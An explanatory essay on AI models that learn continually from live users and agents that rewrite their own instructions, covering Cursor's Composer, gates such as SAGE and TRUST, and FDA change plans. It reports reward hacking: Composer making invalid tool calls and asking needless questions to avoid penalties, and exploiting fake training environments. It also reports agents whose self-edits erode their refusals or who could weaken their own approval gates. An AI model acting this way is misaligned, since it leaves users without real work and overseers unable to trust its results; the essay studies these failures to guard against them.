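Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has released new versions of its own models several times a day, training each one on users' responses to the previous version. By comparison, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor first used this method with Tab, which suggests edits while a programmer types, and then with Composer, an agent that reads files, changes code and runs commands.

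### When a suggestion is worth showing

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts their next edit. If Tab is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it with the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract the programmer, and sometimes their next edit is impossible to predict, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

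A separate filter can make that decision. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor trained Tab itself to avoid bad suggestions, using a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

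0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. At 40%, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average, and at 10% it loses 0.15. Tab therefore learns to apply a 25% threshold without any separate training in predicting acceptance. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would raise the threshold to 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

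The same calculation works for the refund agent. If it gains 1 point for paying an honest claim and loses 50 for paying a fraudster, paying is worthwhile only when the claim is more than 98% likely to be honest. But the shop may not learn of a fraud for weeks, while Tab's users respond within seconds.

### Why each update needs a new release

Tab learns by a *policy gradient* method, which changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. That direction is:

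average of R × ∇ ln π(a|s)

R is the reward, and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of action a in situation s. An accepted suggestion therefore makes similar suggestions more likely, and a rejected one makes them less likely.

The formula is correct only if the average covers actions chosen by the policy being trained. After an update, the existing records come from the previous policy. Importance weighting could correct for this, but it makes the estimates more variable. Cursor gets new on-policy data by releasing the updated model to users. Releasing a model and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

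The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. Nearly all of the improvement came from Tab no longer showing bad suggestions.

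A bad update to Tab does little damage, because the programmer must accept a suggestion before it changes the code. A more likely problem is that an update makes Tab suggest too rarely. If it stops making suggestions in some situation, the records won't show whether users would have accepted them. Policy gradient methods reduce this risk by letting the model act partly at random.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

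Composer can do more harm than Tab because it acts on the user's files. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Simulations can also teach bad habits. Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks to earn more reward there.

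In March 2026, Cursor described how it also trains Composer on real use. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns the responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights. It then checks for significant regressions with evaluations that include CursorBench, its own set of tests built from ambiguous tasks in real sessions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and repeats the process.

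The whole process takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Each update also needs a large batch because the rewards are noisy.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. The first two effects are small. If 10% of requests had previously led to a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would reduce that to about 9.7%. A company would need about 140,000 requests per version to detect such a difference reliably, and the shop would need four weeks to collect that many. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error margins.

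### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first was to make invalid tool calls. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, so that it never received a negative reward.

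Discarded examples cannot reinforce anything directly, so the habit probably grew indirectly. Each ordinary failure lowered the probability of the actions that led to it. Since probabilities add up to 1, other actions became more likely, including broken calls, which were never penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company discovered the problem. The shop would create the same loophole if it excluded conversations that ended in a technical error from its training data.

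In the other, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became less attractive than editing, however often Composer did it. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply, which Cursor noticed through monitoring. It changed the reward function, and the rate stabilised. Tab can also avoid a penalty by making no suggestion, but its reward favours making one when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

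The measure of lasting edits could have made this fault look like progress. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests need an easy edit and 20 need a risky one, and users keep 95% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones. They then keep 86% of all edits. If the agent asks a question instead of attempting any risky edit, that share rises to 95%, but users get ten fewer useful edits.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

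Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores responses. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempt helps reveal a flaw, much like a bug report.

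The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. With GPT-4o, users gave flattering answers high ratings, so the ratings didn't reveal the problem. Programmers can judge an answer better than people seeking advice can, because they can run the code. But code with a security hole may run without trouble for months, and it would score as a success on the measure of lasting edits. Real users are therefore a good check only on faults they notice quickly.

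The two cases at Cursor only partly support the argument. In both, the reward did not reflect a problem that made the product worse, and Cursor's staff had to correct the reward themselves. Monitoring can also reveal cheating in simulations, and cheating there does not directly harm customers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a missing feature in a codebase. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the description of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both.

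### The brakes on the loop

Cursor describes only some of the usual safeguards in its account of Composer's loop, but it may use others.

| Brake | What the account includes |
|---|---|
| Tests before release | Evaluations of each new version for significant regressions |
| Comparison on live users | A/B tests of Composer 1.5, but not necessarily of every version |
| Monitoring after release | Tracking of behaviour, such as how often Composer edits code |
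| Limit on the size of an update | Not mentioned |
| Gradual release of each version | Not mentioned |
| Rollback | Not mentioned |
| Approval of each version by a person | Not mentioned |

A fast cycle also makes testing before release less reliable over time. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad version, the chance of at least one such error could reach 100% after 20 tests, by the corrected bound for the 2015 marketing study. At one test every five hours, 20 tests take just over four days.

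A slow decline is another risk. If each version edited code 1% less often than the one before, no single comparison would look alarming, but the rate would fall by about 29% in a week. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would expose the trend.

Faults that take longer to appear are harder to trace. If users discover a security problem after 30 days, Cursor may have released 144 versions by then. Engineers would have to find the version that wrote the code and the version that first tended to make that mistake. Rolling the model back a month would also undo every improvement made since then.

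### What came after Composer

Composer's successor, Grok 4.5, came from a partnership with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the model's release in July. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering how programmers work with code and agents. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product was renamed Grok Build in November and kept its agent harness, Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

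Users' behaviour therefore still shapes the models, but training on a large dataset collected beforehand is closer to periodic retraining than to a five-hour loop. Grok 4.6 came out five weeks after Grok 4.5. Neither the announcement of Composer 2.5 nor SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) mentions learning from live users, so it is unclear whether the fast loop still runs.

### When feedback arrives hours later

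Most of Composer's interactions were short, and users responded within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Development has gone that way, and the reinforcement learning for Grok 4.7, which Cursor also trained with SpaceXAI, gave more weight to problems that take many hours.

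Feedback on long tasks is less frequent, but Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer, because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. If a task takes ten hours and Cursor updates the model every five, it could release two more versions before the user judges the first one's work, and the data would no longer be on-policy. The company could re-weight the old data, but the weights become unusable over long sequences of actions. It could also slow the cycle until the feedback arrives, which would leave more time for testing. If Cursor kept the five-hour cycle, a faulty version could start ten hours' worth of tasks and pass the fault to its successors before anyone complained.

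A single judgement at the end also gives little information about which step went wrong. If an agent calls a tool that does not exist, receives an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the model's probabilities for its next action. Cursor then trained the model, on that turn only, to give similar probabilities without the hint. This kind of training is called *distillation*, and the model with the hint is the *teacher*.

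### Learning from lessons instead of rewards

Online Experiential Learning, a method from Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, also uses distillation but needs no reward. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, with lessons from earlier games in its context.

In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid. The researchers withheld the rules, so the models had to work them out from messages about what each move did.

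A 4-billion-parameter model initially solved 7.5% of the Sokoban puzzles. It solved 18.2% with lessons in its context and 21.4% after training on the lessons. Training on raw records of play instead raised its score only to 7.8%. On Frozen Lake, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 7.3% to 31.1% with lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's games. Lessons seem to work best when they come from the policy that will use them.

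The researchers also tested how well the model still followed instructions in other tasks after training. Its ability stayed close to the original level when it trained on its own answers, but clearly fell when it trained on the teacher's answers.

A method without rewards has no score for the model to exploit, but it can still teach the model something false. The researchers did not check the lessons against correct answers. In the shop, a model might conclude from a few conversations that customers who mention a lawyer deserve a refund, and training would then build that rule into the weights. The researchers also kept the final version from each round without choosing among candidates, so they had no equivalent of Cursor's regression tests.

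### Updating the model during use

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) describe a faster system in *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service". Developers can connect an existing agent to it by changing one line of code. The system stores recent interactions and trains a small set of added weights on random batches of them while the agent keeps working. It then loads the updated weights into the running model. Each training step takes 5 to 10 seconds.

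In their experiment, a model with 8 billion weights had to obey a list of rules while a second model tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three attempts and adjusted them after each failure. Before any learning, the defending model resisted 27.2% of the time. The researchers gave it 100 such scenarios in five groups of 20, used a program to grade every answer, and compared ways of learning from the scenarios.

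Putting past attacks and feedback in the model's context did not help, and the final success rate with that method was 24.1%. Updating the weights with PPO raised the rate to 49.0%. The best method, SDPO, reached 75.2%. It distills from a teacher that is given the grader's feedback on the earlier attempt. SDPO also caused less forgetting, with a loss of 4.2 percentage points on earlier groups compared with 8.9 for learning in context. These are averages of nine runs on one artificial task, and a rule-checking program gives a much cleaner signal than a user does.

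The system has only 100 scenarios, so it has to reuse its data, whereas Cursor has enough traffic to keep collecting more. The table shows the final success rate for different limits on how many updates a record may stay in use. REINFORCE++ is another policy gradient method.

| Maximum age of a record, in updates | REINFORCE++ | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 43.9% | 68.4% |
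| 50 | Training collapsed | 75.2% |

Reusing records helped both methods up to a point, but REINFORCE++ failed once the records came from policies too different from the current one. It had a limit on the importance weights and a KL penalty, but these limits on update size did not make old data safe to use. The right maximum age depended on the method, and Fallah and colleagues found it by trial and error. The published algorithm does not test an update before loading it into the running agent, so the effects of a wrong maximum age could reach a shop's customers before the shop noticed them.

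## Agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools

CLaaS changes a running agent's weights within seconds. Other agents keep their weights fixed and rewrite their own harness, which needs no training and takes effect immediately.

Most of these systems run the same loop. The agent works through some tasks with its current harness. A language model, often the same frozen one that runs the agent, reads the records and proposes an edit, such as a new line in the instructions. An approval gate then scores the old and edited versions on validation tasks and keeps one for the next round. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers have worked almost entirely on proposing better edits. The usual gate is *greedy*, meaning that it accepts any edit that raises the average score.

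### Four ways to lose safety

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *misevolution* for unintended harm caused by an agent's changes to itself. The paper looks for this harm in changes to the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

To study the model, the researchers tested systems that train on data they generate themselves. In one, called Absolute-Zero, a single model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. All the versions tested became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested every tenth step, safety declined gradually. An agent that had taught itself to operate a computer also stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

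Memory can have a similar effect with no change to the weights. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%.

Another memory experiment closely resembles the refund desk example. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and their ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that resembled past successes but harmed the user or the company. One medical agent advised a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. Without the histories, the models made no such choices. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the experiment shows that memory can mislead an agent but not how often this would happen in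 normal use.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

To test tool creation and reuse, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair invited the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second, using that tool carelessly could do damage, for example if the archive contained a file path that pointed into system folders. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Language models often write insecure code even when they don't keep tools, so this figure does not isolate the effect of keeping them, but a flaw in a stored tool recurs every time the agent uses it. Agents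 were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, and no model refused more than 7.3% of the 371 samples.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps with the best score on programming problems. After 20 rounds, it had selected a workflow that writes three answers independently and combines them. The risk in this seemingly harmless workflow was that the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request can be the most dangerous one.

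Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies. They told the agent to treat memories as references, not rules, and added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the combining step.

| | Before | After the agent's changes | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
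| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

A warning about unsafe projects worked better and raised the best model's refusals of malicious tools to 69%. For one self-trained model, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. These results suggest that it is better to catch a bad change before it takes effect than to repair it afterwards.

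### Gains that collapse

An agent can also lose the ability it is trying to improve. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, rewarding it for each correct program. In one run, its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The same rise and fall appeared in repeated shorter runs with two sizes of model. The kind of problem and the reward never changed, so this was not the usual forgetting that follows a switch of task. Lin argues that the model narrowed onto a few patterns that had earned reward and lost its broader skill. Penalties for moving the weights too far did not prevent the collapse. Stopping soon after the peak and carrying the peak version forward raised the final success rate from 11.8% to 22.2%, although the second figure comes from only three runs.

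Harness edits seem to cause milder losses than the weight changes in Lin's model. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) let agents edit their harness for 30 rounds, using a greedy gate to accept or reject edits. The agents improved quickly at first, then lost some of the gain. Their largest drop from an earlier high averaged 5 percentage points across six combinations of model and benchmark, and was 8.5 points in the worst combination.

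### Why a higher score is not enough

Suppose the shop tests each edit on 100 old conversations. One edit fixes 11 that the agent used to get wrong but breaks 10 it used to get right. The score rises by one point, so a greedy gate accepts the edit despite the 10 new failures.

The other problem is chance, because a language model's output varies from run to run. An edit with no real effect may still change the result in 20 of the 100 conversations. If each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the score rises about 41% of the time, and the greedy gate accepts a useless edit. If the shop tries ten such edits and picks the best, that one will seem to have gained about seven points. This is an example of the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option with the highest estimate usually owes part of its lead to luck. The next edit then builds on the one that was picked by luck.

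### Counting wins and regressions

SAGE replaces the comparison of averages with a comparison item by item. It runs both versions on the same validation tasks and ignores every task on which they agree. Among the rest, it counts w wins, where only the edited version succeeds, and ℓ regressions, where only the old one does. It accepts the edit if three conditions hold:

- w − λℓ > 0
- p < α
- ℓ / (tasks the old version solved) ≤ τ

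The weight of a regression, λ, is at least 1. When λ is 2, an edit needs more than two wins for each regression, so wins must make up more than two thirds of the changed results. In general, the share of wins must exceed λ/(1 + λ). The p-value, p, is the probability of at least w wins among the w + ℓ changed results if the true share of wins were exactly λ/(1 + λ). The designer chooses the limits α and τ.

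With λ at 1, the break-even point is one half, so p is the chance that a fair coin, tossed once for each win or regression, gives at least as many heads as there were wins. This is about 0.36 for five wins and three regressions, 1/256 (about 0.004) for eight wins and no regressions, and exactly 0.5 for the edit with 11 wins and 10 regressions. Weighting regressions more heavily makes the test much harder to pass, as the table shows for an α of 5%.

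| Regressions | Wins needed with λ = 1 | Wins needed with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |

Every edit that passes would also have passed the greedy gate, so SAGE can only be stricter.

Wang and colleagues compared the two gates on mathematics, spreadsheets, questions with search results, questions about office documents, and household tasks described in text. The same program proposed the edits in each case. The table gives the regression rate, which is the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit broke, first with the greedy gate and then with SAGE.

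| Model | LiveMath | SpreadsheetBench | SearchQA | OfficeQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 36.5% → 0% | 16.6% → 0% | 4.8% → 3.7% | 42.8% → 0% | 2.5% → 1.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.5% → 0% | 19.2% → 0% | 2.4% → 2.4% | 38.7% → 0% | 9.6% → 5.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 39.4% → 0% | 13.5% → 0% | 5.9% → 1.3% | 45.6% → 0% | 4.4% → 0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 35.6% → 0% | 20.2% → 0% | 3.0% → 2.7% | 39.0% → 0% | 7.2% → 4.4% |

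A gate that rejected every edit would also have a regression rate of zero, so the final scores matter more. SAGE's were the highest in all 20 combinations, averaging 8.7 points above the greedy gate's. Comparing item by item accounted for 6.2 of those points and the significance test for the other 2.5. On LiveMath, DeepSeek-V4 finished at 48.8 instead of 34.2. These differences are large, but Wang and colleagues do not report how the agents scored before any edits, so it is hard to tell how much of SAGE's gain came from accepting good edits and how much from leaving a decent harness unchanged. They also do not give the values of λ, α and τ, which they tuned on held-out data.

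SAGE needs tasks with a clear pass or fail, and its test covers one edit at a time. If a useless edit changes 20 results, it needs at least 15 wins to pass a 5% test, which happens about 2% of the time. As with the 2015 safety test, this risk adds up over rounds. SAGE also reuses the same validation tasks.

### Limiting errors over many rounds

The *Statistical Gödel Machine* (2025) limits the chance of accepting even one bad edit in a whole run. Its name comes from an older theoretical design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The newer system asks for statistical evidence in place of proof. It divides a total error allowance δ among a planned number of tests, B, and gives test number t:

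δ / (t × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/B))

If 30 planned tests share a total error allowance of 5%, the first test is allowed an error rate of 1.25% and the last about 0.04%. Later edits therefore need far stronger evidence than early ones, but a mature agent's remaining improvements are usually small and hard to detect. PACE, a gate from 2026, avoids this by controlling the error in each round separately, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the error over the whole run.

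Gao and colleagues chose a different promise for their gate, TRUST. It limits the expected share of accepted edits that are harmful, where "harmful" means that the edit lowers the agent's true score by at least a tolerance ε. One bad edit among ten accepted ones is easier to live with than one bad edit out of one, so TRUST can relax its test as it accepts more edits:

error rate this round = share of budget spent × (edits accepted so far + 1)

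The experiments used a total budget of 30% over 30 rounds, or 1% per round if split evenly. With an even split, the first edit is tested at a 1% error rate. An edit that arrives after three acceptances is tested at a 4% error rate, although it still uses only one percentage point of the budget. A language model can allocate more of the budget to edits that look promising, as long as it decides before the validation results come in. The guarantee holds even if the model's predictions are poor.

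The test is anytime-valid, like the one for canary releases. For an edit to pass, its score must reach 100 at an error rate of 1%, or 25 at 4%. The evidence only has to show that the edit is not harmful, so an edit that changes nothing can pass.

TRUST also corrects for reused validation tasks. The proposing model has seen feedback from earlier rounds, so its edits may suit the reused tasks better than new ones. On each task, the gate converts the difference between the two versions to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means they did equally well. With ε at 10 percentage points, a task counts as favouring the edit if the result is above 0.45. TRUST raises that threshold by β times the probability that the task has been used before, so with β at 0.01, it reaches 0.46 once every task is a repeat.

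The experiments tested two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with five runs for each combination of model and benchmark. The gate tested edits on 200 validation tasks, and the researchers evaluated the accepted edits on 300 others. The table averages results across the six combinations and uses the more permissive of two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine.

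| Gate | Gain in score (points) | Accepted edits that were no improvement | Real improvements accepted | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three edits in 900 rounds, and its stricter version accepted none, so the agents stayed safe because they almost never changed. TRUST's lead over the greedy gate in final score is small, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. TRUST's clearer benefit is that its agents hardly ever got worse along the way. Its 2.78% comes entirely from two of the 30 runs. TRUST also rejected about six of every seven real improvements but still ended with the highest average, which suggests that a few good edits provided most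 of the gain.

### What TRUST's theorem assumes

The theorem bounds the expected share of harmful edits among accepted edits by the budget. With the settings above, this allows up to 30% of accepted edits to lower performance by ten points or more each. The measured share was far lower, even though it counted every edit without a real gain as harmful.

The guarantee does not cover losses within the tolerance, and these can add up over several edits. If the shop's agent began with a 90% success rate and accepted five edits that each lowered it by nine points, its success rate would fall to 45%, even though no single edit meets the theorem's definition of harmful. A lower tolerance would reduce this risk but require more validation tasks.

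The validation tasks must also be a random sample of the work the agent will do, and that work must stay the same throughout. Above all, the theorem assumes β is large enough. With β at 0.01 and ε at ten points, it assumes an edit that truly lowers the agent's score by ten points will still appear to lower it by at least eight on reused tasks. Gao and colleagues have no method for working out the right β from data. On one benchmark, setting β to zero raised the share of accepted edits that were no improvement from 10% to 23%, while setting it to 0.03 reduced that share to zero. The shop would have to choose β by judgement, and with 200 tasks and 30 rounds, most of its tests would reuse earlier tasks.

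### The case against relying on a gate

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, raises a more basic objection. Guarantees like these assume that the tasks and the judge come from outside the agent, but an agent that edits itself influences the data the gate uses to evaluate it. Customers may respond to an edit, as they may to any new policy. If the agent also writes its own test cases, the tests will share its blind spots. Sengupta concludes that the guarantee may still hold in practice, but that the proof no longer shows that it does.

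Sengupta's system, SEA, tries to allow for the effect. Its gate runs the old and edited versions on the same tasks, calculates a lower bound on the gain, and accepts the edit if:

lower bound − s × W ≥ −tolerance

W measures how far the edit shifted the spread of rewards, and s is how strongly such changes feed back into the agent's future data. If the lower bound is two points, W is ten points and s is 0.5, the corrected gain is 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 points. The designer has to supply s, because SEA can't estimate it with a guarantee. Sengupta calls the safety of the whole arrangement an open conjecture.

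This gate is also slow. On real software problems, a round with it took about 90 minutes, while the rest of the system needed about seven. Sengupta left it out of the main runs for that reason. In the one run that used the gate alone, it accepted no edits, so the agent was effectively the same as a control that had solved 29 of 52 problems. That run nevertheless solved 36, more than any other configuration. This accidental difference of seven problems is larger than the gain of five over the same control that Sengupta credits to the full system. The result is a good reason to use statistical gates, since a greedy gate would have counted the seven extra problems as progress, but it also shows that a reliable comparison would take many long runs.

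The most serious weakness of a gate is that it checks only what its validation tasks measure. AFlow chose its workflow for programming scores, which did not measure the fall in refusals. Suppose the shop counts a conversation as a success if the customer gives a high rating, and the agent proposes the line "offer a refund before asking for a photograph". The edit might turn eight low ratings into high ones and lower none. SAGE would calculate a p of 0.004 and accept the edit. A stricter α would only make the shop more certain that the edit raises ratings, without checking whether the refunds are justified.

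Some changes may also bypass the gate. In the 100-round simulation, the harmful rule came from an ordinary memory of a well-rated conversation. A shop that tests edits to its instructions but lets the agent save memories freely would have missed that rule.

### Tests from outside the loop

Keeping part of the evaluation out of the agent's reach can reduce its influence over the results. SEA lets the model write tests for a software bug from the bug report alone, and keeps a test only if it fails on the unrepaired code. The agent can then run these tests any number of times, while the official ones stay hidden until the end. Similarly, the shop's staff could label a fresh sample of conversations each month and never show it to the model that proposes edits.

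A gate can also take little work to run when the result is quick to measure. About half of the code edits in one part of SEA could not be applied to the files, and stripping some stray symbols seemed an obvious repair. SEA tested the repair on 34 recorded failures and it fixed none of them, so the gate rejected a change that, in Sengupta's view, a person would have shipped.

Catching unmeasured harm requires safety tests that cover more kinds of harm and can block an update on their own. The tests that Shao and colleagues ran before and after each change would easily have exposed the largest declines. If the shop tested its agent on 50 requests it should refuse, a decline as large as the one in the memory experiment would reduce refusals from about 50 to 27.

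Such a veto should block an edit unless there is good evidence that any loss in safety is below a set limit. TRUST uses this kind of test, but the limit here should be much lower than its ten points. SAGE keeps the old version unless there is good evidence of a gain, but a veto that required good evidence of harm would let through any harm the test was too small to detect. By the 3/n rule, an agent that correctly refuses all 50 test requests could still have a failure rate of up to 6%, and the shop would need about 300 correct refusals without a failure to rule out a rate above 1%. It should rerun these tests after every batch of new memories and tools, as well as after edits to the instructions.

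### Safeguards that learn too

Fixed safety tests and rules can become outdated as an agent changes. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) freezes the model that does the work and lets the safety components around it adapt. After each task, the system revises a set of safety instructions, memories, skills and permissions based on what went wrong. A separate guard model judges risky steps. After 512 tasks, the system trains the guard on its past verdicts, penalizing missed dangers more heavily than false alarms. Clipping limits each update, and a KL penalty discourages the guard from moving far from its original version.

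The researchers ran several systems through the same 1,024 tasks in a fixed order.

| System | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| SafeCoEvo, kept fixed | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strongest rival, which also adapts | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo, only the harness adapts | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| SafeCoEvo, harness and guard adapt | 14.0% | 76.1% |

SafeCoEvo became both safer and more useful, so the safety gain did not come simply from blocking more. Most of the improvement came from the written safety knowledge, which can change after every task. One task in seven still ended badly.

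The benchmark also gave the system feedback after each task on whether the outcome had been unsafe. The refund desk gets no such feedback, and may learn of a fraud weeks later or never. A safeguard that learns from incomplete feedback could misevolve in the same way as the agent. If nobody reports the frauds that got through, the feedback will make the safeguard look too strict. SafeCoEvo tests each new guard on a validation set, but its written safety rules take effect on the next task, so they would need a gate as much as the agent's instructions do.

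### What a self-modifying learner can guarantee

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a limit that applies however an agent chooses its edits. It concerns *capacity*, the flexibility of a family of prediction rules. The usual measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Small capacity limits how much noise a family can fit along with real patterns, and unlimited capacity removes that limit.

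An agent that edits itself can move from one family of rules to another, so the theorem covers the set of all rules it could ever reach. The agent is guaranteed to learn from a finite amount of data, whatever the data look like, if and only if that set has bounded capacity. An agent that keeps adding features because each one improves its score can lose this guarantee even though no single step looks unwise.

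The paper proposes a rule with two gates. An edit must keep the agent inside a family whose capacity is at most K, which the designer fixes in advance. It must also lower the validation error by more than 2e + τ, where τ is the smallest gain worth having and e is roughly:

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of validation tasks and δ is the allowed chance of error. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted edit is a real improvement of at least τ. The designer can reuse the same validation tasks for any number of edits, because the bound covers every rule in the family at once. TRUST needs β, whose value is uncertain, for the same purpose.

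A language-model agent would need a great deal of data for this bound to be useful. Suppose the agent can change only an instruction file of 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The capacity is then finite but could be as large as about 15,600, the number of bits needed to specify such a file. With 200 validation tasks, e is nearly 9, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing e to five percentage points would take about six million tasks. The theorem also assumes that data keep coming from one fixed source, which Sengupta doubts. In practice, the theorem is a reason to limit the length of an agent's instructions and the number of its tools, which a shop can do even if nobody can calculate a useful bound for them.

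The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot weaken the gate, and the same condition applies to SAGE and TRUST. An agent that gains when its edits pass also gains by lowering the threshold for passing them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring changes to it to pass a second gate, though they do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting that second gate. For the shop, enforcing the gate from outside is simplest. The agent can propose edits to its instructions, but the test conversations, thresholds and comparison program should be on a system where it has no write permission.

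## Approving future updates in advance: the US rule for learning medical devices

When a regulator has to approve updates, neither the agent nor the company can release them on its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical software, such as programs that read scans, before a company may sell it. This works well for software that stays the same, but a company that retrains its software in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally has to apply again. A company that wants to retrain every few months must either go through repeated reviews or leave patients with an older and possibly worse version.

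In December 2022, Congress changed the law to let a company submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application, describing changes it expects to make to the device later. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The device must be safe and effective without any of them, so a company cannot sell a faulty product on the promise that learning will fix it.

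The law also guards against changes accumulating from one product to the next. FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A company that relies on such a comparison must use the older device as it was before any changes under that device's plan. Otherwise, each changed version could become the basis for another product, and small changes could add up to a device very different from anything FDA had reviewed.

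### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. It is guidance, so companies may take another approach that satisfies the law. FDA reissued it in August 2025 with the same three parts.

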